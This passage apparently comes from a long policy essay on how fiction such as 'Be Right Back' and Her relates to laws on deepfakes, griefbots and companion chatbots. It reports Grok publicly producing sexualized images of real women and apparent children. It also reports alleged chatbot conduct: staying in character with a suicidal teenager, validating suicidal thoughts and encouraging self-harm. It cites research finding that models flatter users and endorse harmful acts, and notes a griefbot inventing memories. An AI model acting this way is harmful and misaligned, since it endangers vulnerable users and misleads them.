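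The technology has improved a great deal since 2024, and political deepfakes have become common. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* describes AI videos telling British viewers that the country would have a 32-hour working week and that frequent travellers would face extra tax checks. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had said only to a reporter, with a small label marking it as AI-generated. None of this looks much like the secret forgery in the scenarios, and the Republicans made their deepfake openly.

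The films' lesson about belief holds best for fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance director, were deepfakes. The forgers needed to convince only one person for about an hour. Reliable totals for deepfake fraud are hard to get because victims often can't tell whether the voice on the telephone was a clone.

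### The Biden robocall

Defenders of the scenarios can say that elections went well because people had worried about forgeries. The best test of that claim is a call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, on behalf of the political consultant Steve Kramer.

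On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. That was unusually fast for a federal regulator. Warnings had helped, since the commission had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November. But the inquiry was mostly about protecting consumers from scams and nuisance calls, and the ruling was possible because the 1991 law already covered recorded voices. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million under another existing rule, against disguising the number a call comes from.

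New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under ordinary laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The defense argued that the primary was a meaningless poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. A law written for election deepfakes might have led to a conviction, but the defense could still have made the same argument. PolitiFact noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Kramer could have hired an impersonator.

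The case for early warning is stronger in Ukraine. Two weeks before the fake surrender video appeared, the government told citizens to expect one, and few people seem to have believed it when it came. The scenario gave officials something specific to do in advance, and doing it took little effort. The scenarios do not easily explain the delay in acting on sexual images, since a legislature can address both political forgeries and sexual images in the same session, as California's did.

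People who warned about election deepfakes also foresaw that the warnings could do harm. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, cites a 2024 survey in which 56 percent of people were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on the general election and 46 percent were unsure whether they had ever seen one. In its review *Don't Panic (Yet)*, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and divert attention from other harms.

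### The girls in Aledo

Victims did more than imagined scenarios to bring about the federal law on sexual images. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an app to turn pictures of her and her friends into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Sharing them was already a crime in Texas, but Snapchat took about nine months to remove them, and did so after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. In January 2024 a sexual deepfake of Taylor Swift received 47 million views on X before the platform suspended the account that posted it.

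Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that June. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or fake, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Under the wording test, the 48-hour rule points to the nine months that images of Berry stayed on Snapchat, rather than to a film.

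Officials had been slow to act partly because the images were easy to avoid. Specialized sites hosted 94 percent of the pornographic deepfakes that Deeptrace found in 2019, and the people shown in them were mostly entertainers whom few legislators knew. After schoolgirls in a senator's own state became victims, almost nobody in Congress voted against the bill.

### Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of X discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the result publicly beneath her picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Such abuse was growing elsewhere too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British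 charity, found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

Governments responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and on 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation. The next day, the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue. X first limited image generation to paying customers and then said Grok would no longer undress real people.

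In Britain, the scandal sped up a law that already existed, much as the hackers of 1983 sped up a bill that Congress had been considering for years. On 9 December 2025, three weeks before the scandal, a minister answered a parliamentary question about how the government was protecting the public and MPs from deepfakes. The minister replied that sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Parliament had also passed an offence of making one in June 2025, but the government had not yet brought it into force. It did so on 6 February 2026, less than six weeks after the images began to spread.

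The EU took 11 months to ban nudification apps. The package of amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include a ban, but Parliament had added one by its vote in March, and the amended act came into force in July. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Eleven months was quick for a legislature of 27 countries, and lawmakers again had convenient legislation to add the ban to, since the package was already moving for other reasons.

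Officials didn't need a story to describe what Grok was doing, because anyone with an account could see it. In Britain, however, the older fear of election forgeries persists. LBC reports that Full Fact wants the government's elections bill to make deepfake videos of politicians a criminal offence.

The new sexual-image laws also have gaps. The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines an intimate image by nudity or explicit sexual conduct, which covers DeepNude's images and the pictures from Aledo. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis and may fall outside that definition. British law also covers images of people in underwear or see-through clothing. According to 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, X users have also moved on to nonconsensual images that AI has altered only slightly, which are much harder to spot. Although Congress based its definition on real victims, some newer victims may still be unable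 to use the law.

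## "Be Right Back" and chatbots of the dead

Most of the people depicted in the deepfakes that moved legislators to act were alive and could complain, but AI can imitate the dead just as well. A griefbot, or deadbot, is a chatbot or avatar that imitates a dead person using data they left behind. People who write about griefbots often mention "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror* first broadcast in February 2013.

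In the episode, Martha's partner, Ash, dies in a car accident, and she discovers she is pregnant. A friend tells her about a service that uses Ash's posts and messages to write to her in his style. Martha lets it use private videos and photographs too, and it begins talking to her on the phone in Ash's voice. Finally she orders a body for it, which looks like Ash and does whatever she says but has none of his moods. She takes it to a cliff and tells it to jump, then can't bear to lose it. Years later it is still in her attic, where her daughter visits it at weekends.

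The episode is about the harm to Martha. The copy can't replace Ash, but it is too good for her to give up. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) retells a Greek myth with a similar plot. Laodameia ordered a likeness of her dead husband. Her father burned it because he feared it was prolonging her grief, and she killed herself.

### From Roman Mazurenko to griefbot services

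In 2016 the technology entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda made one of the first real griefbots to attract wide attention. Her friend Roman Mazurenko had died in an accident, and she used his text messages to build a chatbot that answered as he might have. She had watched "Be Right Back" after his death, and in an interview with The Verge she asked whether such a bot helped people let go or was "just having a dead person in your attic". Some of Mazurenko's friends refused to use it, and one former colleague wrote that Kuyda had missed the lesson of the episode. The episode was therefore the reference case from the start for both Kuyda and her critics.

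Companies later began selling chatbots of the dead. The journalist James Vlahos recorded his dying father's memories for a "Dadbot" and then founded HereAfter AI, which sells a similar service. Project December became famous in 2021, when the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used it to talk to an imitation of his fiancée eight years after her death. Spitale and Germani (2025) recount in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that OpenAI temporarily cut off the service's access to its language model, citing concern about bots mimicking real people without their consent. Project December now uses its own models and charges $10. In China, a basic avatar costs as little as 20 yuan (about $3), and a company called Super Brain offers phone and video calls from replicas of dead relatives.

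Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe (2026), in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, distinguish services that play back what a person recorded from those that generate new sentences in the person's style. HereAfter AI works largely by playback, while Project December and You, Only Virtual generate new speech, as the service in the episode does. Some companies also sell the kind of open-ended arrangement that goes wrong for Martha. Undark (2024) reports that You, Only Virtual promises customers that they will "never have to say goodbye", while Seance AI intends its griefbot for short-term use, to give a sense of closure.

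A patent that Dazed attributes to Meta describes a similar idea for social networks. Software would learn from a user's posts, comments and messages, then keep replying to friends after the user's death, and might simulate a video call. The law firm Reed Smith compared the patent with the episode and noted that the patent, unlike the episode, would let users decide beforehand which of their messages the software may learn from. A patent does not mean the company will build the product.

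Other replicas of the dead are made for an audience. Fans of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI video of him without asking his parents, who said it "exposed scars". In autumn 2025 users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, made clips of Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her clips of him, and OpenAI suspended videos of King at his estate's request.

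In May 2025, an Arizona court sentenced the driver who had shot Chris Pelkey dead in a 2021 road-rage incident. At the hearing, Pelkey's family played a video in which his AI likeness told the killer, "I believe in forgiveness." The video could not answer questions, and Pelkey's sister had written the script. Courts routinely hear from victims' relatives, so she could have read the same words in her own name. The judge said he "loved that AI" and imposed ten and a half years, one more than prosecutors had requested. It is unclear whether the video affected the sentence.

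### A television plot in law journals

Lawyers have used "Be Right Back" much like a hypothetical case. Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja (2020) borrowed its title for a book chapter on what rights people have over avatars of themselves after death. They follow Martha from emails to phone calls to the artificial body, and remark that at this last stage the story seems to go from creepy to possibly illegal, though the episode never discusses whether this is legal.

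JURIST's *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law*, a 2022 commentary, describes Edwards and Harbinja's analysis as based on the episode's hypothetical scenario. The analysis covers who may collect a dead person's data, who owns it, and who controls the person's name, voice and likeness. The commentary gets the plot wrong, describing Martha as a man mourning his husband, but it rightly notes that the precedent doesn't fit HereAfter AI, whose subjects sign an agreement and record their own material before they die. That may settle many of the questions about consent, but not who is responsible if a bot reveals a family secret or makes a mourner dependent.

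Edwards and Harbinja published an article on privacy after death in 2013, the year "Be Right Back" was broadcast, so the episode gave them a vivid example of a question they were already studying.

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of Cambridge kept the method but wrote new plots. Their 2024 article *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* describes three fictional companies. In the first scenario, a chatbot imitating a woman's grandmother starts recommending a food delivery service. In the second, a dying mother leaves a bot for her eight-year-old son, and it begins to suggest that they will meet in person. In the third, an elderly man secretly buys a 20-year subscription to a bot of himself, and his adult children can't cancel the messages that arrive in his name. Like Russell with *Slaughterbots*, they used fiction to show dangers that a more famous story had missed. They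 argue that a griefbot should require the consent of both the person it imitates and the person who will talk to it.

Kozlovski and colleagues also invented a case, and a footnote credits "Be Right Back" and the film *Marjorie Prime* as inspirations. Their Anne Clark dies in 2040 after years of recording interviews and journals for her family's use. Unlike Ash, she has agreed to everything, so the case shows what can go wrong even with consent. One problem arises when a person's values allow several reasonable choices. If Anne could reasonably have advised her daughter either to take a job or to refuse it, no amount of data about Anne can determine which advice she would have given. The software picks one, and the daughter hears it as her mother's advice. Even a well-made griefbot can therefore offer only what Anne might have said, though the companies' marketing often suggests more.

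Outside law, scholars have concentrated on the mourner, as the episode does. *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (Lindemann, 2022) examines users' dignity, autonomy and well-being, and leaves privacy, accountability and data protection to future research. A philosopher interested in grief would probably have started with the mourner even without the episode.

### Rules for dead performers

California's law on the use of dead people's likenesses began with a dispute over Dracula. In 1979 the state's supreme court ruled that Bela Lugosi's heirs had not inherited a right to control the use of his likeness as the count. The legislature gave the heirs of celebrities such a right in 1985, 28 years before "Be Right Back". The right now lasts for 70 years after death and covers people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because they died.

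In 2024 California added a rule on digital replicas, the legal term for computer-made likenesses or voices of identifiable people. Anyone who puts a replica of a dead celebrity into a film or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes them at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentaries and satire. New York passed a law in 2020 that protects performers for 40 years after their death if they lived in the state. At first, film-makers could use a replica without consent if they added a clear notice that nobody had authorized it, but the state tightened the law in December 2025.

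These laws show the entertainment industry's influence. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA campaigned for them, digital replicas were a central issue in its 2023 strike, and Governor Newsom signed California's 2024 bill at the union's headquarters. Neither statute would have protected Ash, because he was not famous and Martha talked to his copy at home rather than putting it in a film.

Congress is considering a wider right in the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right in their own voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), platforms would have to remove AI-generated images of people who had not licensed them. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June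 18* (2026) puts a platform's possible liability at up to $750,000 per work. In July the bill was pending before the full Senate.

The NO FAKES Act's sponsors present it as a law for everybody. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn on protecting people "from artists and songwriters to students and everyday Americans". But the bill's full title is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, and the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, supports it (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). When senators released the first draft in 2023, they cited a song that faked the vocals of Drake and The Weeknd. By the wording test, the title points to the music business, and the bill's history shows no link to *Black Mirror*.

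The rules for the right after death also reflect the industry's needs. In the 2025 version, heirs would have kept the right for ten years. They could then have renewed it, up to a limit of 70 years, only if they were still using the dead person's voice or likeness in public. These terms suit a singer's estate, but an ordinary family that wanted to be left alone would have lost the right after a decade.

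A right in voice and likeness could apply to Ash's phone calls and his artificial body, but hardly to the emails, which copy only his writing style. Kuyda's chatbot of Mazurenko also began as text. Because the right would pass to heirs, the people deciding whether to allow a griefbot would often be the ones who wanted to use it.

### An ordinary person's messages

If a man dies without a will, US law does little to stop anyone from turning his messages on a social network or his sister's phone into a chatbot. Peacock's *When the Dead Text Back* summarizes the position in Victoria Haneman's 2025 article *The Law of Digital Resurrection*. The right to privacy ends at death. Copyright does not protect much of what people write in emails and texts, and it gives nobody a right to have the data deleted.

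Most states have adopted a model law on access to a dead person's accounts. If the man had used the network's tool to name someone, that person would have taken over his account. Otherwise, his will would have applied. He had named no one and left no will, so the company's terms of service apply, as they do for many Americans, because most die without a will. The model law does not require companies to offer permanent deletion.

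Haneman proposes a right for the dead person's representative to have the data deleted within twelve months. She would regulate access to the data rather than the finished imitation, and would treat private griefbots separately from commercial replicas of celebrities. The proposal would cover the social network's copy but would not obviously affect the messages on the sister's phone, and services such as Project December can work from text that a mourner supplies.

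Laws in other countries differ, though few protect the dead directly. The EU's data protection law excludes the dead, but France lets people leave instructions about their data, and Italy lets heirs exercise some of a dead person's data rights. Britain offers nothing beyond contract law. In Canada, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine* finds no clear ban on using a dead person's data, although companies may not disclose it without consent for 20 years after the death.

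Some rules protect the mourner instead. California and New York have companion chatbot laws that focus on the living user and may apply to some griefbots. The EU's AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", and Kozlovski and colleagues say it is unresolved whether bereavement counts. Thirteen years after the episode, legal scholars have studied Martha's situation in detail, but legislators have mostly written rules for people like Robin Williams. Actors and musicians have organizations that lobby, while ordinary people have little reason to think about griefbots before they die.

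### What mourners report

The delay matters less if griefbots do not harm the people who use them. Journalists still frame the question of harm in the episode's terms. Mundell (2026), in *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones*, asked whether the technology is a helpful aid or closer to scenes from *Black Mirror*. Much of the direct evidence comes from three small interview studies.

Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, nine of them men. Four had set one up to imitate the person they had lost, and most of the others had used a companion app as a friend or partner. Grief researchers worry that a bot that talks like the dead will stop mourners from accepting the loss and returning to social life, but the interviews suggested "the opposite effect".

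Three of the four imitations got little use. One woman talked to an imitation of her father for three or four hours over a few weeks, a man talked to one of his father for six to ten hours, and another man talked to one of his fiancée for 11 hours over seven months. The fourth participant, a software engineer, had used his own chatbot of his father occasionally for five years, mainly so that his daughters could talk to their grandfather. This resembles the last scene of the episode, except that the engineer stays with his daughters and explains the chatbot's answers.

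Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for one month to two years. Most reported relief. One woman, who felt guilty for having thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, felt that her grandmother's deadbot was forgiving her. Many were wary of becoming dependent.

The study also found a problem that the episode doesn't show. Another woman showed an old photograph to the imitation of her grandmother, and it replied with a story about a scarf on a windy day. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the software had invented it. Others let go of memories of unpleasant traits, such as a father's sternness, because they did not want the imitation to have those traits.

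*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study in which 16 bereaved people each had one session with two versions of a chatbot, one that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about them. A researcher checked every reply. Several participants found it comforting, and one said it gave her the closure she needed. Their greatest fear was contact that never ended, though they usually feared it for someone else, such as a brother still struggling with the death.

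People who have not used griefbots share that fear. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 members of the public in Guangdong for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, and many expected dependence and prolonged grief. Their answers show how plausible Martha's story seems, but are not evidence that griefbots cause these harms.

None of the three studies of users documented a case like Martha's, but they were unlikely to find one. Roughly 10 percent of bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning lasts six months or more and disrupts their lives. If mourners who build griefbots are typical, there is about a two-in-three chance that a group of four would include nobody with the disorder. Lu and colleagues cite a rate of 49 percent after violent or accidental deaths like Ash's. In the Colorado study, ten of the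 16 participants chose a grandparent and none chose a partner. Of the 52 people in the three studies, only two had used a chatbot to imitate a dead partner.

None of the studies had a comparison group of mourners without chatbots, and people badly hurt by a griefbot may not have volunteered. A review of 30 articles, *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, found reductions in grief and depressive symptoms, but it also covered online therapy, support groups and memorials, so the reductions can't be attributed to griefbots.

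The systems were also weaker than current ones. Project December used GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the Colorado researchers used GPT-4. Users often said a wrong word or a forgotten fact reminded them they were talking to software. One participant in Colorado gave up on the imitation of his stepfather after it greeted him with a phrase his stepfather would never have used. The flaws that torment Martha may therefore have protected real mourners, and better models will have fewer of them.

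There is also a dispute about whether Martha's attachment is harmful. Many psychologists now think mourners benefit from keeping a bond with the dead, and most people keep one, for example by talking at a graveside. Index on Censorship mentions a ritual that the Chinese philosopher Xunzi described in the third century BCE, in which someone played the dead person so that the family could be with them again. *Never say goodbye* (2026), a study of documentaries and six companies' websites, argues that researchers who ask whether griefbots help or hinder "healthy" grieving neglect their own assumptions about what normal grief is. Still, a bond can stop a mourner from working, sleeping or seeing friends, and future studies could measure these effects without deciding how long anyone should grieve.

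### What the episode leaves out

In "Be Right Back", the service asks Martha to agree before it uses private videos, but nobody has asked Ash. The episode doesn't pursue this because the story is about Martha. In real cases, the dead person's consent has caused more open conflict than mourners' dependence has. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in a 2018 school shooting in Florida, created an AI version of him to campaign for gun control, and the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in 2025. In India in 2024, an AI-generated video showed the dead daughter of the Tamil Tigers' founder urging Tamils to fight for freedom. Neither could have agreed, since the technology did not exist when they died. Oliver's parents knew him well and may have judged correctly what he would have wanted, but the makers of a political video have much less claim to know.

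Commerce appears only briefly in the episode, when the imitation of Ash suggests that Martha buy the body, which Edwards and colleagues call "a tremendous piece of upselling". JURIST finds the law unclear on whether a griefbot of a coffee drinker could recommend a brand of coffee. HereAfter AI's chief executive said that the company did not plan to use its recordings for marketing, but that statement would not bind a later owner. Data brokers already buy and sell the personal information of the living, and a griefbot company would hold two valuable sets of data, the dead person's messages and the mourner's replies. Misuse of this kind is still largely a prediction, as election deepfakes were in 2018, but a rule against advertising in a dead person's voice would cost honest companies little. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, suggest another inexpensive safeguard, that a griefbot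 should perhaps never start a conversation.

The episode also gives only Martha a say over Ash's copy. Real people leave parents, children, former partners and friends who may disagree, as Mazurenko's friends did. California's law on dead celebrities lets the heirs who together hold more than half of the rights decide such cases. No comparable rule covers families arguing about an ordinary person's griefbot, so whoever has the messages can go ahead.

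## The film Her and rules for companion chatbots

In 2017 Eugenia Kuyda, who made the chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, released Replika, a companion chatbot. Companion chatbots talk to a user over weeks or months as a friend, partner or therapist might. Unlike the Mazurenko chatbot, Replika does not imitate a particular person. Film audiences had already seen the idea of such software in Spike Jonze's *Her*, which opened in American cinemas in December 2013. No legislature passed a law specifically on companion chatbots until 2025.

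In the film, Theodore Twombly, who is lonely and in the middle of a divorce, buys a talking operating system that names itself Samantha and reads his email. They fall in love. Samantha later admits to talking with 8,316 other people and being in love with 641 of them, and then leaves along with all the other operating systems. Theodore is heartbroken, but he writes a kind letter to his ex-wife and sits on a roof with a friend. He is an adult who always knows that Samantha is software, and the company that sold it never tries to keep him talking.

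### A week in May 2024

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, in a voice called Sky. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her" on X that day. Users had often said that Sky sounded like Samantha, the AI in the film, according to Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024). OpenAI paused the voice the following Monday. That evening Scarlett Johansson, who played Samantha, said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT and she had refused. She called Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice, and her lawyers had written to the company, as Gerut (2024) reported in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*.

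OpenAI replied that Sky was the voice of a different professional actress (Grantham-Philips, 2024), and Altman said the company had cast the actress before approaching Johansson. Whether anyone meant to copy Johansson is still disputed. But the law on imitating voices was old. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for Bette Midler against Ford, which had hired one of her backing singers to imitate her in a commercial.

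Politicians responded quickly to the dispute. On 21 May, Representative Don Beyer used it to urge the House to take up his 2023 bill on AI model transparency (Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Bill Would Answer Questions About Possible Use Of Scarlett Johansson’s Voice* (2024)). On 5 June, Representative Nancy Mace invited Johansson to testify before a subcommittee that had been studying deepfakes (letter published by the House Oversight Committee (2024)).

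*Her* therefore helped people recognize a possible harm within days, because anyone who had seen the film could hear the resemblance. But that harm was the imitation of a performer's voice, while the film is about a user who becomes attached to a voice. Senators had already drafted the NO FAKES Act to address voice imitation in 2023. OpenAI itself raised the problem of attachment in August 2024, when it reported that some testers had used language suggesting a bond with the new model, such as "This is our last day together."

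By then, a boy in Florida had been dead for five months.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide on 28 February 2024. The public learned of it in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented personalities. For months Setzer had confided in a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and the lawsuit describes highly sexualized conversations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) reproduces some of the messages. When Setzer wrote that he thought about killing himself, the chatbot stayed in character, objecting and begging him not to leave, but did not point him to a crisis line or an adult.

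In March 2023, before Setzer's death, *The Brussels Times* reported that a Belgian father of two, anxious about climate change, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which he had come to believe was a real person. In December 2024 a Texas family sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged their autistic 17-year-old son to hurt himself and suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to limits on his screen time.

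Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from going to his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

These are allegations, and suicide rarely has one cause. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

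### What is known about dependence

Many teenagers use companion chatbots. A survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72 percent had tried one, according to Government Technology. Minnesota's attorney general put the figure at roughly half, with 24 percent using one at least weekly and 11 percent daily. The two estimates probably cover different products.

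The evidence that use leads to dependence is weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) cites a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which the few who treated it as a companion reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. But lonely people may be more likely to seek a companion, and about 12 percent of companion users in another study gave loneliness as their reason for using one. The committee also cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the app.

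A Stanford experiment comes closer to showing a cause, though it did not concern suicide. Computer scientists reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human respondents. A single conversation with a flattering model left participants more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it, yet they trusted the model more and wanted to use it again. A company that measures success by use therefore has a reason to keep the flattery.

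A 2026 paper on "artificial intimacy", however, found that many users value companions as emotional support alongside their human relationships, and that they often know the companion is not a person but feel attached anyway, as Theodore does.

### Which duty answers which harm

New York acted first, with a law in its May 2025 budget that took effect that November. It requires companion services to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. The services must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of each conversation and at least every three hours after that. In June 2026 New York legislators passed a stricter bill that would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)).

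In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October. A second law, SB 1119, followed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The table lists the main duties under California law beside the cases and studies that legislative staff cited when explaining the bills.

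| Duty in California | Law | Closest case or study |
|---|---|---|
| Have a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to a crisis line | SB 243 | Setzer |
| Tell users that the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably be misled | SB 243 | The Belgian man who believed Eliza was real |
| Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | SB 243 | Long sessions on Character.AI |
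| Take steps to stop the chatbot producing explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct | SB 243 | Setzer; reports from other parents |
| Report each year on suicide prevention, from July 2027 | SB 243 | None; the state lacked figures |
| Limit minors' time with the chatbot | SB 1119 | Two hours' average daily use |
| Alert parents to a threat of self-harm | SB 1119 | Raine |

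The match is close, but some duties would have done little in the case that prompted them. If OpenAI's account of Raine's conversations is right, ChatGPT had already done what SB 243 requires many times. That may explain why the next law involves parents. The version that went to committee in July 2026 required companies to notify parents within 12 hours, but only if the child's account was linked to theirs.

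The reminder that a chatbot is not human fits the Belgian case, where the man had lost track of the difference. It helps less when a person knows this and is attached anyway. For such people, *Her* would have been a better guide than the drafters' concern with deception, since Theodore would have learned nothing from a notice every three hours.

Earlier versions of SB 243 went further to prevent users from becoming dependent on chatbots. Until at least July 2025, the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The committee's example was an unprompted "I miss you" to a user who had gone quiet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the clause restricted speech and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify the restriction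 for adults. The law that Newsom signed does not include the clause. The July 2026 version of SB 1119 had similar rules, but only for children. It banned excessive flattery and attempts to discourage children from taking breaks, and by default limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day.

### China and Congress

China addressed dependence more directly. Its internet regulator published draft rules on 27 December 2025, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* presents as a response to "AI companion addiction". The draft barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. It called for companies to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before minors used emotional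 companions. It also barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives, which would have ruled out many griefbots.

Five agencies issued China's final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026)). Commentators trace them to general worries. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults. The rules also aim to protect national security, which neither *Her* nor the American lawsuits would suggest. The draft banned content that endangers it (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026)).

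Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, some covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". A separate bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

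### Looking for the film in the record

Committee staff in California wrote long analyses of SB 243 in April and July 2025, and neither mentions *Her*. The first refers to fiction only in saying that companions have gone "from science fiction to ubiquity". The second discusses Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, and ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. In his statement, Padilla gave the death of the teenager in Florida as the reason for the bill, saying it made the danger "evident".

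The film appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), where staff cited Altman's habit of likening ChatGPT to the AI in *Her* as evidence that general-purpose chatbots can be companions too. This is an unusual role for a fictional precedent, because staff used the company's own advertising, which drew on the film, to show what the product was for. The point had some practical value because industry groups had argued in 2025 that general-purpose models did not belong in the law, but SB 243 already covered such models by then.

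Samantha fits SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot well. The definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". But these phrases also make sense to someone who has never seen the film, and when trade groups called them vague, staff defended "social needs" by citing the psychologist Abraham Maslow. These papers are not transcripts, so a member may have mentioned *Her* aloud. They also do not show what legislators in New York or Washington had in mind.

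Social media was a more important model. California had restricted "addictive feeds" for minors in 2024, and a pediatricians' group supported SB 243 by comparing chatbots' rewards to those on other digital services. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that this model is the problem, because many of the bills copy age checks and blanket bans that had not worked for social media. Ambrose was writing for a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. If the argument is right, a comparison with an earlier real harm distorted these bills, as happened with the Bulgarian gangs in the Netherlands.

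### Eleven years or six months

| Starting point | To New York's law, May 2025 | To SB 243, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Her* opens, December 2013 | 11 years 4 months | 11 years 9 months |
| Press reports the Belgian death, March 2023 | 2 years 1 month | 2 years 6 months |
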